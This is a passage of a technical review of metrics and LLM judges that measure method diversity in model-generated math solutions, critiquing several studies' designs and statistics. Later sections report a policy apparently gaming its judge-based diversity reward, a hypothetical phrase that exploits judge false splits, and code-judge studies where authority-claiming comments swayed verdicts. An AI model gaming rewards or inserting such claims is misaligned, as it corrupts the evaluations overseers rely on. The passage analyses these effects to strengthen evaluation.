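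As a made-up example, suppose every solution has 100 distinct words, and a rewrite that keeps the method replaces 30 of them. The two versions share 70 words out of 130, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 70/130 = 0.46. On a problem with little scaffolding, a solution by another method might replace 60 words, for a distance of 0.75. On a problem with a lot of scaffolding, it might replace only 20, for a distance of 0.33. Rewording then produces a larger distance than changing the method on the second problem, but not on the first.

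This test splits natural solutions into a high-overlap half and a low-overlap half. It doesn't construct matched-wording pairs, so the different-method pairs in the high-overlap half aren't necessarily closer in wording than the same-method pairs. The result therefore shows that the measures lose accuracy as shared text increases, but not that they would rate a matched-wording pair as more similar than a rewrite pair.

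The halves may also differ in other ways. Each contains only ten problems and 40 labelled pairs, and the annotators agreed less often on geometry and counting than on algebra. If the high-overlap half contains more geometry, less reliable labels could explain part of the drop.

### Adding one more method to a set

Researchers mostly use these measures to score sets of solutions, so Lee and colleagues also tested them on sets. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models (models not trained further to follow instructions): Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-32B. GPT-5.2 grouped the correct solutions by method. The researchers then drew two sets of four solutions, one covering more methods than the other, and checked which set got the higher diversity score. They repeated this 500 times per problem.

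The comparisons have three tiers. Tier 1 compares one method with two, Tier 2 compares two with three, and Tier 3 compares three with four. Besides bigram and cosine distance, the researchers tested three other measures:

- *Self-BLEU* scores how much each solution's wording overlaps with the rest of the set, using a formula from machine translation. Subtracting it from 1 gives a diversity score.
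- *Distinct-Equations* is the number of different equations in a set divided by the total number of equations.
- *Reasoning Path Divergence*, or RPD, compares summaries of the solutions' steps.

All five measures did fairly well in Tier 1 and much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to surface variety. Four solutions that use the same method look much alike, so almost any measure can tell them from a set that mixes methods. When both sets contain several methods, both already vary in wording, so the extra method is harder to detect.

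That is plausible, but the design also makes the later tiers harder for any measure that averages over pairs. A set of four solutions has six pairs. Because the researchers spread the solutions as evenly as possible across methods, the number of pairs with different methods is fixed:

| Tier | Set with fewer methods | Set with more methods | Different-method pairs out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 by one method | 2 + 2 | 0 against 4 |
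| 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 against 5 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 against 6 |

The sets differ by four pairs in Tier 1 but by only one in the other tiers. Suppose a measure responds to method with some random error and scores 80% in Tier 1. If the errors are normally distributed and stay the same size, reducing the difference from four pairs to one lowers the expected score to about 58%. A measure's score could therefore drop sharply after Tier 1 even if its errors had nothing to do with wording.

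Mistakes in GPT-5.2's grouping would also affect results more in the later tiers. If two of the four supposed methods in a Tier 3 set are really the same, both sets contain three methods and there is no right answer. Whatever its cause, the drop still matters to anyone who wants to use such a score to detect a fourth method. But the rewrite test is stronger evidence that the measures follow wording.

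Lee and colleagues repeated the test with four embedding models, and all four got worse in Tiers 2 and 3. Two were general models, BGE-M3 and one from OpenAI, and two were designed for code, Nomic Embed Code and Jina's code model. The team chose the code models as specialised alternatives because few embedding models for mathematics accept long texts. The same drop appeared with sets of six solutions and on problems from OlympiadBench.

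To check whether averaging over a set had caused the failure, Lee and colleagues compared single pairs. Cosine distance had the lowest concordance for all three models' solutions, and bigram distance had the highest for two of them. Scores were in about the same range as in Tier 1 and varied a lot between problems. They take this as evidence that the distances themselves are at fault. But the test compares a same-method pair with a different-method pair, which is the Tier 1 contrast, so it can't explain the drop in the later tiers.

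Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning that word counts miss, but cosine distance between them identified the different-method pair less reliably than bigram distance, which only counts neighbouring words. These were ordinary solutions, where a new method usually brings new vocabulary, so bigram distance may lose its advantage on pairs with matched wording.

### Comparing summaries of the steps

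Ju and colleagues designed RPD to avoid the problems of embedding a whole solution. They prompt a language model, Qwen3-14B, to summarise each solution in three to five steps. The steps should be abstract about numbers and variables but specific about the method, such as "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate." Qwen3-Embedding-8B then turns each step into a vector.

Suppose the shorter summary has steps a₁, …, aₘ and the longer one has steps b₁, …, bₙ. For each step of the shorter summary, the procedure finds the closest step of the longer one:

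dᵢ = the smallest value of 1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all j

RPD = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

Here cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) is the cosine of the angle between the two steps' vectors. The measure matches each step of the shorter summary with its closest counterpart in the other, so the order of the steps doesn't matter and a more detailed version of the same solution should get a low score. When the summaries have the same number of steps, which must happen often with only three to five, the result can depend on which solution comes first.

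Summarising removes much of the wording but keeps the steps that different methods share. In the angle bisector problem, all six solutions use the angle bisector theorem to find the pieces of length 5 and 4. If a three-step summary covers the theorem, the pieces and the final length, summaries of two different methods may differ only in the last step. If that step's closest match is at distance 0.3 and the other steps match perfectly, RPD is only 0.1. Two summaries of the same method could easily score as high if Qwen3-14B described the shared steps in different words.

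The main evidence for RPD comes from a test on 100 problems. Each measure picked the two solutions to a problem that it rated most different, and an LLM judge decided whether they used different strategies:

| How the pair was chosen | Judged different |
|---|---|
| RPD | 53% |
| Cosine distance between embeddings of the summaries | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B's own choice after reading the summaries | 44% |
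| Cosine distance between embeddings of the full texts | 40% |
| At random | 27% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that comparing steps is better than comparing whole texts. The order of the results supports this conclusion, but the differences are uncertain because, with only 100 problems, the 95% interval for RPD alone runs from about 43% to 63%. Qwen3-14B also both wrote the summaries and acted as the judge, and it read the summaries along with the full solutions when judging. If a summary made two similar solutions sound different, that mistake could affect both RPD and the judge.

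The judge also seems to have used a loose standard. Qwen3-14B had earlier looked for different strategies in the 1,600 problems the sample was drawn from, and found only one strategy in 58% of them. At that rate, about 42 of 100 randomly chosen problems would have more than one strategy, but RPD succeeded on 53. In the later test, the researchers instructed the judge to assume that the solutions shared a high-level strategy and to look for differences within it, so the judge probably counted smaller differences.

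Another difficulty is that one of the paper's own example problems has no answer. It asks for the largest a for which ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution, but a cubic equation has a real solution for every a. Ju and colleagues had no answer key for these problems, so they could not limit their test to correct solutions. It is also debatable whether the example's two solutions use different methods. One looks for critical points of (x³ + 1)/x and the other looks for the point where the line y = ax touches the curve y = x³ + 1, but both lead to x³ = 1/2. RPD ranks this pair above 90% of all pairs, while the full-text distance puts it near the middle.

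In the pairwise test by Lee and colleagues, which used only correct solutions, RPD did not beat bigram distance. This doesn't contradict the original result from Ju and colleagues. Both groups found that RPD did better than the cosine distance between full texts, but Ju and colleagues did not compare RPD with a word-overlap score. They also considered only the most distant pair for each problem, while Lee and colleagues compared pairs drawn at random, so a measure could do well on one test and poorly on the other. RPD uses a language model and an embedding model, so it takes much more compute than counting word pairs, and it has not yet proved more accurate on ordinary solutions.

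Ju and colleagues also used RPD to select training data, with better results. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 100 problems with three solutions each. On the hardest problems in a MATH test set, the model solved 77.2% in at least one of 16 attempts when they chose both the training problems and the solutions at random, and 79.3% when they used RPD to choose both. It solved 78.4% when they used RPD to choose only the problems, and 77.4% when they used it to choose only the solutions. Only choosing solutions requires telling methods apart within a problem, and it added just 0.2 points on its own, so the overall gain is weak evidence that RPD can tell methods apart.

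### What happens when training rewards these scores

Lee and colleagues also trained models with three rewards for diversity. The first, called DQO, rewards embeddings that point in different directions. The other two come from versions of the training procedure by Hu, Zhang and colleagues. One rewards low word overlap, and the other rewards equations that appear in no other attempt. For comparison, they trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers.

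The table gives the expected number of methods among 16 correct solutions, according to GPT-5.2. The figures for trained 3B models are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correctness only | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| Embedding diversity | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| Low word overlap | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Unusual equations | 1.75 | 1.57 |

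All four kinds of training reduced the number of methods. On the smaller model, the three diversity rewards did no better than rewarding correctness alone, given that results varied by about 0.1 between runs. They did worse on the larger model, but the table shows only one run of each there.

The rewarded scores behaved differently. Under the procedure by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, both text diversity and equation diversity rose between training steps 25 and 100. To find out where the increase in text diversity came from, Lee and colleagues wrote the score as

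text diversity = α · (average distance within methods) + (1 − α) · (average distance between methods)

where α is the share of pairs with the same method. They attribute 80.6% of the increase to larger distances between solutions with the same method.

That percentage depends on α, so it isn't clear evidence that the model learned to vary its wording. If 80% of pairs shared a method and all pairs moved apart equally, same-method pairs would contribute 80% of the increase without having moved apart more than the others. The percentage does show that the score can rise mostly through pairs that add no new method.

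The result for equations is easier to interpret because the researchers controlled the mix of methods. They compared sets of four solutions that all used one method with sets in which two solutions used one method and two used another. Equation diversity rose sharply in the single-method sets and stayed fairly stable in the mixed ones. The model had learned to write the same method with more varied equations, and the reward could not distinguish this from finding a new method.

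### Physics solutions and the comparison with novices

Teachers might prefer embeddings to a language-model judge because an embedding model needs to read each solution only once, whereas a judge would need 31,626 comparisons to cover every pair among 252 students' solutions to one problem. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) examined whether distances between embeddings are useful for grading, using 992 handwritten solutions to four problems from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich.

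GPT-5.4 transcribed each solution in five styles, ranging from plain text that stayed close to the handwriting to a structured summary with fixed headings. The researchers instructed it not to solve, correct or grade anything. They then used nine embedding mechanisms from only four models. One was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, six were variants of Jina Embeddings v4, and two averaged the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

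For each pair of solutions to the same problem, they compared embedding similarity with the difference between the scores human graders gave. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Each row covers 18 combinations of embedding mechanism and similarity formula.

| Transcription | Best correlation | Median correlation |
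|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.142 | 0.130 |
| LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas | 0.172 | 0.145 |
| Formulas described in words | 0.182 | 0.160 |
| Account of the solution in prose | 0.190 | 0.157 |
| Structured summary | 0.198 | 0.145 |

More similar solutions tended to get slightly more similar scores, but the relationship was weak everywhere. Grouping the solutions gave a similar result. In the best arrangement, 73.1% of solutions belonged to groups of at least five, and scores within those groups typically spanned about seven points, even though the researchers had used the human scores to choose the best number of groups. Someone grading a new exam would not have those scores.

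These correlations are with scores rather than methods, and even a perfect measure of method would correlate poorly with scores. It should place texts A and B far apart, although both would get full marks for the tangent problem, and place A close to a copy that loses marks for an algebra mistake. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer note that students can earn similar scores by different valid routes, and suggest comparing embeddings with human labels of strategy in future work.

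Their small synthetic experiment is more relevant to wording. It consists of 20 statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised engine that turns heat into work. Five statements are correct and express the same relationship in different ways. One, for example, gives the work per cycle as Q(1 − T₁/T₂), where Q is the heat taken from the hot reservoir and T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the cold and hot reservoirs. Each correct statement has three flawed copies with nearly the same wording:

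- One uses temperatures in degrees Celsius.
- One turns the ratio upside down, giving Q(1 − T₂/T₁).
- One gives Q·T₁/T₂, which is the heat the engine rejects instead of the work it does.

Sorting the statements by wording gives five groups of four, each containing a correct statement and its flawed copies. Sorting them by physics gives four groups of five, with one group of correct statements and one group for each mistake.

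Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer embedded the statements with text-embedding-3-large and drew them as a network in which similar statements attract each other. The groups were hard to see with ordinary cosine similarity. They became much clearer when the researchers first subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, an obvious remedy for scaffolding because it removes what all the texts have in common. However, these were the five groups based on wording, so subtracting the average made the influence of wording more visible rather than that of the physics.

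The experiment varies correctness and wording but not method, so it contains no matched-wording pairs. The flawed copies are nearly correct, so a measure of method could reasonably place most of them close to the original. The evidence about method comes from the five correct statements, which ended up in different groups although most of them use the same formula. This evidence covers only one embedding model and 20 short statements, and the paper shows the result only in drawings. Of the 190 possible pairs of statements, 30 have the same wording, and 40 are both correct or contain the same mistake. Comparing the average similarity of these two kinds of pair would have quantified the effect.

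The paper describes embeddings as behaving like the novices in experiments where people sort physics problems into groups. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, citing Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), write that experts tend to sort by the underlying physical principle and novices by surface features. For instance, a novice might group all the problems about blocks on ramps, while an expert might separate those that need conservation of energy from those that need Newton's second law.

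Such experiments have the same difficulty as tests of embeddings. If every ramp problem in the set also required conservation of energy, experts and novices would produce the same groups. The result therefore depends on which problems are chosen, and Kortemeyer co-wrote a 2012 paper on how to select them.

The comparison helps describe the drawings, but no one measured how similar the embeddings are to people's judgments. In the earlier experiments, people sorted problems rather than answers, and no physicists or students sorted the 20 statements. A physicist might well have put the Celsius mistake next to the correct statement with the same wording, since the two differ only in their units.

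### Embeddings trained on students' algebra

All the embeddings described so far came from models trained for other purposes. Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies*, trained a model to represent how students solve algebra problems. Their data came from an educational game, *From Here to There!*, where students transform one expression into another by tapping and dragging its parts. The game records every intermediate expression, so each solution is a sequence of expressions with no prose.

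The researchers first used existing models to turn each expression into a vector. These vectors mostly reflected which problem a student was solving. To capture what the student did, they subtracted each vector from the one that followed:

δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

Here hₜ is the vector for the expression after step t. If one student changes x + 1 + 1 to x + 2 and another changes y + 5 + 5 to y + 10, both add two numbers, so the changes should have similar vectors even though the expressions differ. In plots of a sample from ten problems, the changes grouped by type of operation, such as addition or factoring, with no obvious grouping by problem. Subtracting the vectors thus removed much of what was specific to a problem. This suggests that the method may handle renamed variables, but the researchers did not test it on rewrite pairs.

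They then used 81,306 sequences to train a second model to combine the changes into one vector for the whole solution. During training, the model processed each sequence twice, with different random parts of the network switched off. It learned to make the two resulting vectors similar and to push the vectors of different sequences apart. This training needs no human labels, but it never teaches the model that two different sequences can share a method. If two students carry out the same independent steps in different orders, training treats their solutions as different.

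To find out what the vectors contained, Pradhan and colleagues trained small additional models to recover facts about each solution from its vector alone. They compared the results with those from a simple average of the expression vectors:

| Task | Simple average | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the types of action used (micro-F1) | 80.9% | 86.1% |
| The same, with every type counting equally (macro-F1) | 18.2% | 21.8% |
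| Reconstruct the sequence of actions | 71.6% | 77.0% |
| Classify the solution as optimal, suboptimal or incomplete (micro-F1) | 96.0% | 88.9% |

Training made it easier to recover actions and their order from the vectors but harder to tell how efficient a solution was. The low macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, indicate that even the trained vectors contained little usable information about many of the rarer actions.

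These tasks show that the vectors record what students did, but no one labelled the strategies, so the tasks don't show whether the distance between two vectors corresponds to a difference in method. Two students could also add and multiply in different orders while following the same idea, so different actions don't always mean different methods.

Pradhan and colleagues also used the distances to predict how much students learned. They measured a student's strategy diversity as the average cosine distance between their solutions, and conformity as the similarity of their solutions to the most common optimal ones. Both predicted higher test scores after the game, even when the researchers controlled for earlier scores. On the state mathematics test, one standard deviation more diversity was associated with about 5 more points, and one standard deviation more conformity with about 10.

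These links suggest that the vectors contain something relevant to learning, but not necessarily the range of methods a student uses. The diversity score averages over all of a student's attempts, so it might also rise when the student works on a wider variety of problems.

Researchers could apply the same training approach more directly to wording by using pairs of texts instead of one sequence processed twice. They could train a model to give similar vectors to the two texts of a rewrite pair and different vectors to the two texts of a matched-wording pair. They would have to test the model on new problems and on types of edit left out of training, since it might have learned to ignore only the changes it was trained on.

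## How LLM judges fail when they compare solutions

Unlike an embedding, a strategy judge can take instructions about which differences to ignore. Lee and colleagues found that it needs these instructions, because in early trials with simpler prompts it often separated solutions that used the same strategy but differed in notation, formatting, verification steps or how they stated the same idea. Such a judge might separate Text A from a copy that differs only by substituting c = −1/4 back into the equation at the end.

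Lee and colleagues don't report how often each difference caused a split, or how well the simple prompts matched human labels. The trials therefore show what can mislead a judge, but not how much each later change to the prompt helped.

### Repairing the prompt

The most direct fix is the prompt's list of differences for the judge to ignore. Most of them, such as variable names and verification steps, are easy to recognise. Equivalent reformulations of one idea are harder to recognise, and the prompt is not consistent about them. Its example of two different viewpoints is slope as a ratio and slope as a trigonometric angle. But the slope of a line is the tangent of its angle with the x-axis, so a judge could just as well call one a reformulation of the other.

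The prompt also includes an instruction to merge solutions when in doubt. The judge has to decide whether one sentence can explain why both solutions work, and the answer depends on how general that sentence is. For example, "set the discriminant to zero" fits A and A′ but not B, while "write down the condition for tangency and solve it for c" fits all three. "Count the arrangements of the coloured cubes" fits both D and E, even though they count the towers by different methods.

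Before finishing, the judge has to check whether each pair of groups differs in the core mechanism or only in execution. It merges groups that share a mathematical tool, structure and viewpoint. This step can undo false splits but not false merges, because the judge never has to check whether the solutions within a group belong together.

The last two repairs make the judge less likely to split pairs, which tends to increase false merges. Suppose the judge's estimate of how much two solutions differ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for pairs with the same method and 2 for pairs with different methods. If the judge splits every pair above 1, it falsely splits 16% of same-method pairs and falsely merges 16% of different-method pairs. If the instruction to merge in doubtful cases raises the cut-off to 1.5, false splits fall to 7% but false merges rise to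 31%.

Giving the judge a list of differences to ignore is safer. If the judge follows the list, wording affects its impression less, so false splits can become rarer without more false merges. A test with only rewrite pairs couldn't distinguish this improvement from a higher cut-off.

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu and colleagues give the judge a general rule instead of a list. Their description of the judge includes variable names and verbosity as differences to ignore, but the mathematics prompt in their appendix includes neither. The rule in that prompt is to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are "completely distinct", and not because of sub-steps or implementation details. The judge must also state its classification criteria before grouping the solutions. This makes its decisions easier to inspect, but the criteria can change from one set of attempts to the next. For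 the angle bisector problem, the judge could count one method in one set and three in another.

Better instructions about wording can't prevent every misleading split. Sun and colleagues told the judge to ignore variable names, but it still counted solutions with invented steps as separate methods because their reasoning did differ. The prompt presented both solutions as correct, so the judge had no way to report an invented step.

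### Agreement with human labels

Lee and colleagues developed their final prompt on a separate set of solutions that they had labelled themselves, and kept the 80 pairs with independent human labels for the final test. The result is therefore not inflated by tuning the prompt to the test pairs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, but they made their errors in different places. In this table, the row for contested pairs follows by subtraction:

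| Pairs | GPT-5.2 correct | Claude Sonnet 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 68 | 68 |
| 64 clear pairs, where both annotators agreed | 62 | 57 |
| 16 contested pairs, which the researchers settled | 6 | 11 |

GPT-5.2 made two errors on the 64 clear pairs, a rate of 3% with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 11%. That interval may well be wider after accounting for several pairs coming from each problem. Claude made seven errors, a rate of 11% with an interval of 5% to 21%. The difference between the two judges could be due to chance. Even if Claude made the same two errors as GPT-5.2 and five more, an exact test on those five pairs would give a p-value of 0.06.

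The judges also disagreed with each other despite their equal totals. One scored five higher on the clear pairs and the other scored five higher on the contested ones, so they must have given opposite verdicts on at least ten of the 80 pairs.

GPT-5.2 matched 6 of the 16 contested labels, which is compatible with guessing, since a coin toss would match about 8 and there are so few pairs. The judge was also told to merge in doubtful cases, an instruction the annotators never saw, and this may also explain the result. If the researchers settled most contested pairs as different methods and the judge merged them, most of its ten mismatches would be false merges. This explanation is speculative because Lee and colleagues don't break these pairs down by label.

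Contested cases can be much more common when solutions are less explicit. Asano, Litman and Walker (2025), in *Can LLMs simulate the same correct solutions to free-response math problems*, studied 404 solutions that university students had explained aloud to a robot. Coders who sorted the solutions by underlying formula agreed with an average kappa of only 0.491. In one dialogue, students told the robot to use "the same ratio" as in the previous step. One coder took this to mean multiplying by a known ratio, and the other took it to mean an equation in which surface area divided by paint equals 3. When a text supports both readings, a judge that disagrees with the final label isn't necessarily wrong. Technical problems during the sessions also caused some of the disagreement, because they made it hard for coders to find where a math problem began.

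### Why these figures don't measure false splits and false merges

Lee and colleagues don't divide the judges' errors by type, so GPT-5.2's two errors on clear pairs could be false splits, false merges or one of each. Even a breakdown wouldn't show whether the judge compares method or wording, because in ordinary solutions the wording usually changes with the method. Both solutions in a pair also came from the same model, so two solutions that use the same method are more likely to be worded alike. A judge could therefore have a low error rate on these pairs and still fail on most rewrite pairs and matched-wording pairs.

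Some of the 80 pairs had large bigram and embedding distances despite using the same method, and others had small distances despite using different methods. GPT-5.2 was right on 97% of the clear pairs, so it probably does more than compare wording. But this doesn't show how it would perform if the wording always pointed to the wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues also don't say whether the judge saw each pair on its own or as part of a larger set. In their main experiments, it groups up to eight solutions at once, which may be harder than comparing two.

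The paper reports only distances for its L1 and L2 paraphrases of solutions, not verdicts from the judge. Showing the judge each original with its paraphrases would give a false-split rate for each level. The material for that half of a controlled test already exists, but the matched-wording pairs for the other half would still have to be built.

Sun and colleagues don't report testing their judge on either kind of constructed pair, and neither do Hu and colleagues in the main text of their paper. Rashid and Kellis tested judges on controlled texts, but had them pick out disguised problems instead of comparing solutions. A direct test of a strategy judge may exist elsewhere.

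### How much the choice of judge changes a result

Lee and colleagues also used Claude to recount the methods of the 3B models that they had trained with different diversity rewards. The table gives the expected number of methods among 16 correct solutions, with one training run for each row:

| Training | According to GPT-5.2 | According to Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 2.13 |
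| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Low word overlap | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Unusual equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Both judges counted fewer methods after every kind of training, so that conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-5.2. But they ranked the trained models differently. GPT-5.2 counted the most methods in the model rewarded for unusual equations, where Claude counted the fewest. The model rewarded for low word overlap used 0.27 fewer methods than the one rewarded for correctness alone by GPT-5.2's count, but only 0.04 fewer by Claude's.

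Either judge is probably reliable enough to show that training greatly reduces variety. But when two training procedures differ by only a tenth of a method, switching judges could reverse the choice between them.

### Changed names and comments in code

The closest controlled tests of how LLM judges respond to superficial edits use computer programs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes six types of edit that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as renaming variables and adding comments, and tests whether they change LLM judges' verdicts on correctness.

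Longer variable names generally made judges too lenient. The effect appeared when names grew by only two characters, and it increased with length. Comments that claimed authority or declared the code correct had a similar effect. In one example, a judge correctly rejected a faulty program but accepted it after the researchers added a comment claiming authority. Other edits, including misleading descriptions of the task, tended to make judges too harsh.

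A program and its renamed copy are much like a rewrite pair, because they use the same algorithm in different wording. However, the judges in these tests assess whether a program is correct, not whether two programs share a method. The tests show that variable names can affect a judge even when they are irrelevant to its question, but they don't show how large the effect would be when a judge compares methods. A judge that overrates programs with long names might still recognise that two of them use the same algorithm. But if only one has long names, the judge might wrongly decide that the other contains an error and report a difference between them.

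The tests don't measure false merges, because they include no programs that use different algorithms but have nearly the same text. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that earlier studies of how superficial cues affect code judges often cover only one type of bias or one task and use protocols that are hard to compare.

Researchers could also make a rewrite pair by adding a false claim to one copy of a solution, such as "This argument uses a completely different idea from the usual one", and leaving the mathematics unchanged. A judge that compares methods should still judge that the two copies use the same method. It makes sense to remove such claims when building matched-wording pairs, but adding them here would test whether the judge believes what a solution claims about itself. This test matters most when a model is rewarded for appearing original.

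### Rewarding a judge's verdicts

Lee and colleagues tried using a strategy judge as part of the reward when training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems. GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run throughout training, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge instead. Qwen2.5-3B made eight attempts at each problem, and the judge grouped the correct ones by method. Each correct attempt received a bonus that depended on the size of its group.

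They tried three formulas. The second, with α = 2, reduces the penalty for being in a large group, because eight attempts give only a rough idea of how common a method is.

| Formula | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root: 1/√n | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Smoothed: √((1 + α)/(n + α)) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Linear: 1/n | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Under the square-root formula, a group of n solutions earns n · 1/√n = √n in total. Eight correct solutions earn 2.83 in one group, 3.65 in groups of seven and one, and 4 in two groups of four. The model gains most from spreading its solutions evenly. The linear formula gives every group a total of 1, so it rewards the number of methods but not an even spread.

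Based on these totals, if all eight solutions use one method and the judge wrongly splits them into two groups of four, the model's total bonus rises by 41%.

After training, Lee and colleagues counted methods with both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the reward:

| Training | According to the Qwen judge | According to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.03 | 2.30 |
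| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Square-root bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Linear bonus | 1.71 | 1.49 |

Training with the square-root bonus reduced the number of methods by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, the held-out judge. Training for correctness alone reduced it by 16% and 22%, respectively. Compared with correctness training, the bonus made little difference to Qwen's count, which it was supposed to raise, and made GPT-5.2's count fall much further. GPT-5.2 counted more methods than Qwen in the base model's solutions, but within the first few training steps it counted fewer.

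Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge recognised. The reversal is good evidence for this, because it appears under all three formulas and not in the model trained for correctness alone. But they don't identify what the model changed in its solutions. It may have changed the wording, the choice of intermediate steps or something else that Qwen treats as a new method.

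The result also depends on GPT-5.2 being right. Its instructions favour merging, so it might have merged solutions with small but real differences that Qwen detected. The Qwen judge used essentially the same instructions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Claude's published counts don't cover these three models, and Lee and colleagues report no human labels for their solutions. Human labels for the solutions that Qwen separated and GPT-5.2 merged would show which judge was right.

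The experiment used one model size, and the results come from one run per formula. In the earlier experiments, the number of methods typically varied by about 0.1 between runs. The models trained with a judge bonus scored 0.29 to 0.36 below the one trained for correctness alone, so chance is unlikely to explain all three results.

### Why passing a test doesn't protect a judge

Passing a test with hundreds of rewrite pairs and matched-wording pairs shows that a judge makes few errors on texts like those in the test. But training changes the texts the judge compares, because each update makes highly rewarded solutions more common. If a writing habit causes false splits, solutions with that habit earn more reward, so the model will use it more often.

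Suppose one ordinary solution in 1,000 contains an unusual phrase, and the judge puts 60% of solutions with that phrase in a group of their own, whatever their method. A test with 400 solutions has a 67% chance of not containing the phrase at all. Even in a very large test, the problem would be hard to detect, because the phrase raises the rate of false splits by only 0.06 percentage points.

During training, the phrase raises a solution's expected bonus. Under the square-root formula, a solution in a group of eight gets a bonus of 0.35. With the phrase, it has a 60% chance of getting 1 instead, so its expected bonus is about 0.74. If half of the model's solutions eventually contain the phrase and the judge reacts as before, it will wrongly isolate 30% of all solutions, and its original test result will no longer describe its performance.

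If the judge falsely merges a new method with a common one during training, the model gets no extra reward for finding the new method and may stop using it. If it does stop, the judge's error no longer shows up in the data, because no new solutions use that method.

A researcher can reduce these risks by repeating the test during training, with new pairs built from the current model's solutions. A held-out judge also helps, as Lee and colleagues demonstrated. If it increasingly disagrees with the judge used for the reward, something has probably gone wrong. But both judges can make the same mistake, especially if they share a prompt, so someone should also read a sample of the solutions that received the largest bonuses.

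### Better pass@k from rewarding rare methods

Hu and colleagues report more encouraging results with Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, their procedure for giving common methods less weight. They used a larger model from the same family as the judge in each case, such as Qwen2.5-72B when training Qwen2.5-7B. They summarised performance by the average height of the pass@k curve from k = 1 to some maximum K, which they call AUC@K. For Qwen2.5-7B and K = 64, the results were:

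| Test | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | Rare methods rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| MedCaseReasoning (medical cases) | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

The gains are largest on the two mathematics tests. At K = 256, the new procedure still led on AIME, but on Humanity's Last Exam it only matched the untrained model, at 0.291. For Qwen3-8B, it also did better than two other procedures designed to preserve exploration. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 0.217 at K = 64, compared with 0.201 for DAPO and 0.205 for a procedure that concentrates updates on uncertain tokens.

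These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, because pass@k doesn't count methods. Their models trained with a judge bonus solved between 64.3% and 66.2% of OlympiadBench problems in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32), compared with 64.4% for the model trained for correctness alone. Yet GPT-5.2 found fewer methods in the solutions from the models trained with the bonus. An improvement in pass@k is therefore weak evidence that a judge has increased the number of methods.

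The weighting used by Hu and colleagues could improve pass@k even if the judge couldn't distinguish between methods. Suppose the judge put all the correct attempts at each problem in one group and the wrong ones elsewhere. With α = 1, the only correct attempt at a hard problem would keep its full weight, while each of seven correct attempts at an easy problem would get a weight of 1/7. Training would then focus more on hard problems, which could improve pass@k. To rule this out, the researchers could train another model with groups of the same sizes but with the correct solutions shuffled among them. The main text reports no such comparison.

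The weighting also applies to wrong attempts, so a wrong attempt that uses a rare method gets a larger penalty than one that uses a common method. This may discourage the model from trying unusual methods that it can't yet carry out.

Hu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is. Entropy fell under standard training but stayed higher and more stable under their procedure. As they note, tokens can vary without the method changing, so this result doesn't show that the model used more methods.

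Their human evaluation is more relevant. They collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those that shared a core idea, and checked how many of the methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained Qwen2.5 model covered the same share of methods as the original instruction-tuned model on 16 problems and a larger share on the other four. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five human methods and the original found two. On a counting problem with four human methods, the trained model found three and the original found one.

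This score is better evidence of variety than pass@k because people identified the methods, but it depends on how many of the 32 attempts are correct. Suppose a problem has five methods and a model uses each equally often. With 4 correct attempts, it would cover 59% of the methods on average, and with 12 it would cover 93%. A model that became more accurate could therefore cover more methods without changing how it chose among them. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by always counting methods among 16 correct solutions.

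The human evaluation also compares the trained model only with the model before training. To test whether the judge's groupings made the difference, Hu and colleagues would need to include the model trained with standard reinforcement learning. Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions from all three models, labeled by people or a held-out judge, would show whether their procedure avoided the loss of methods that Lee and colleagues observed.

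## What tests with disguised problems and statements add

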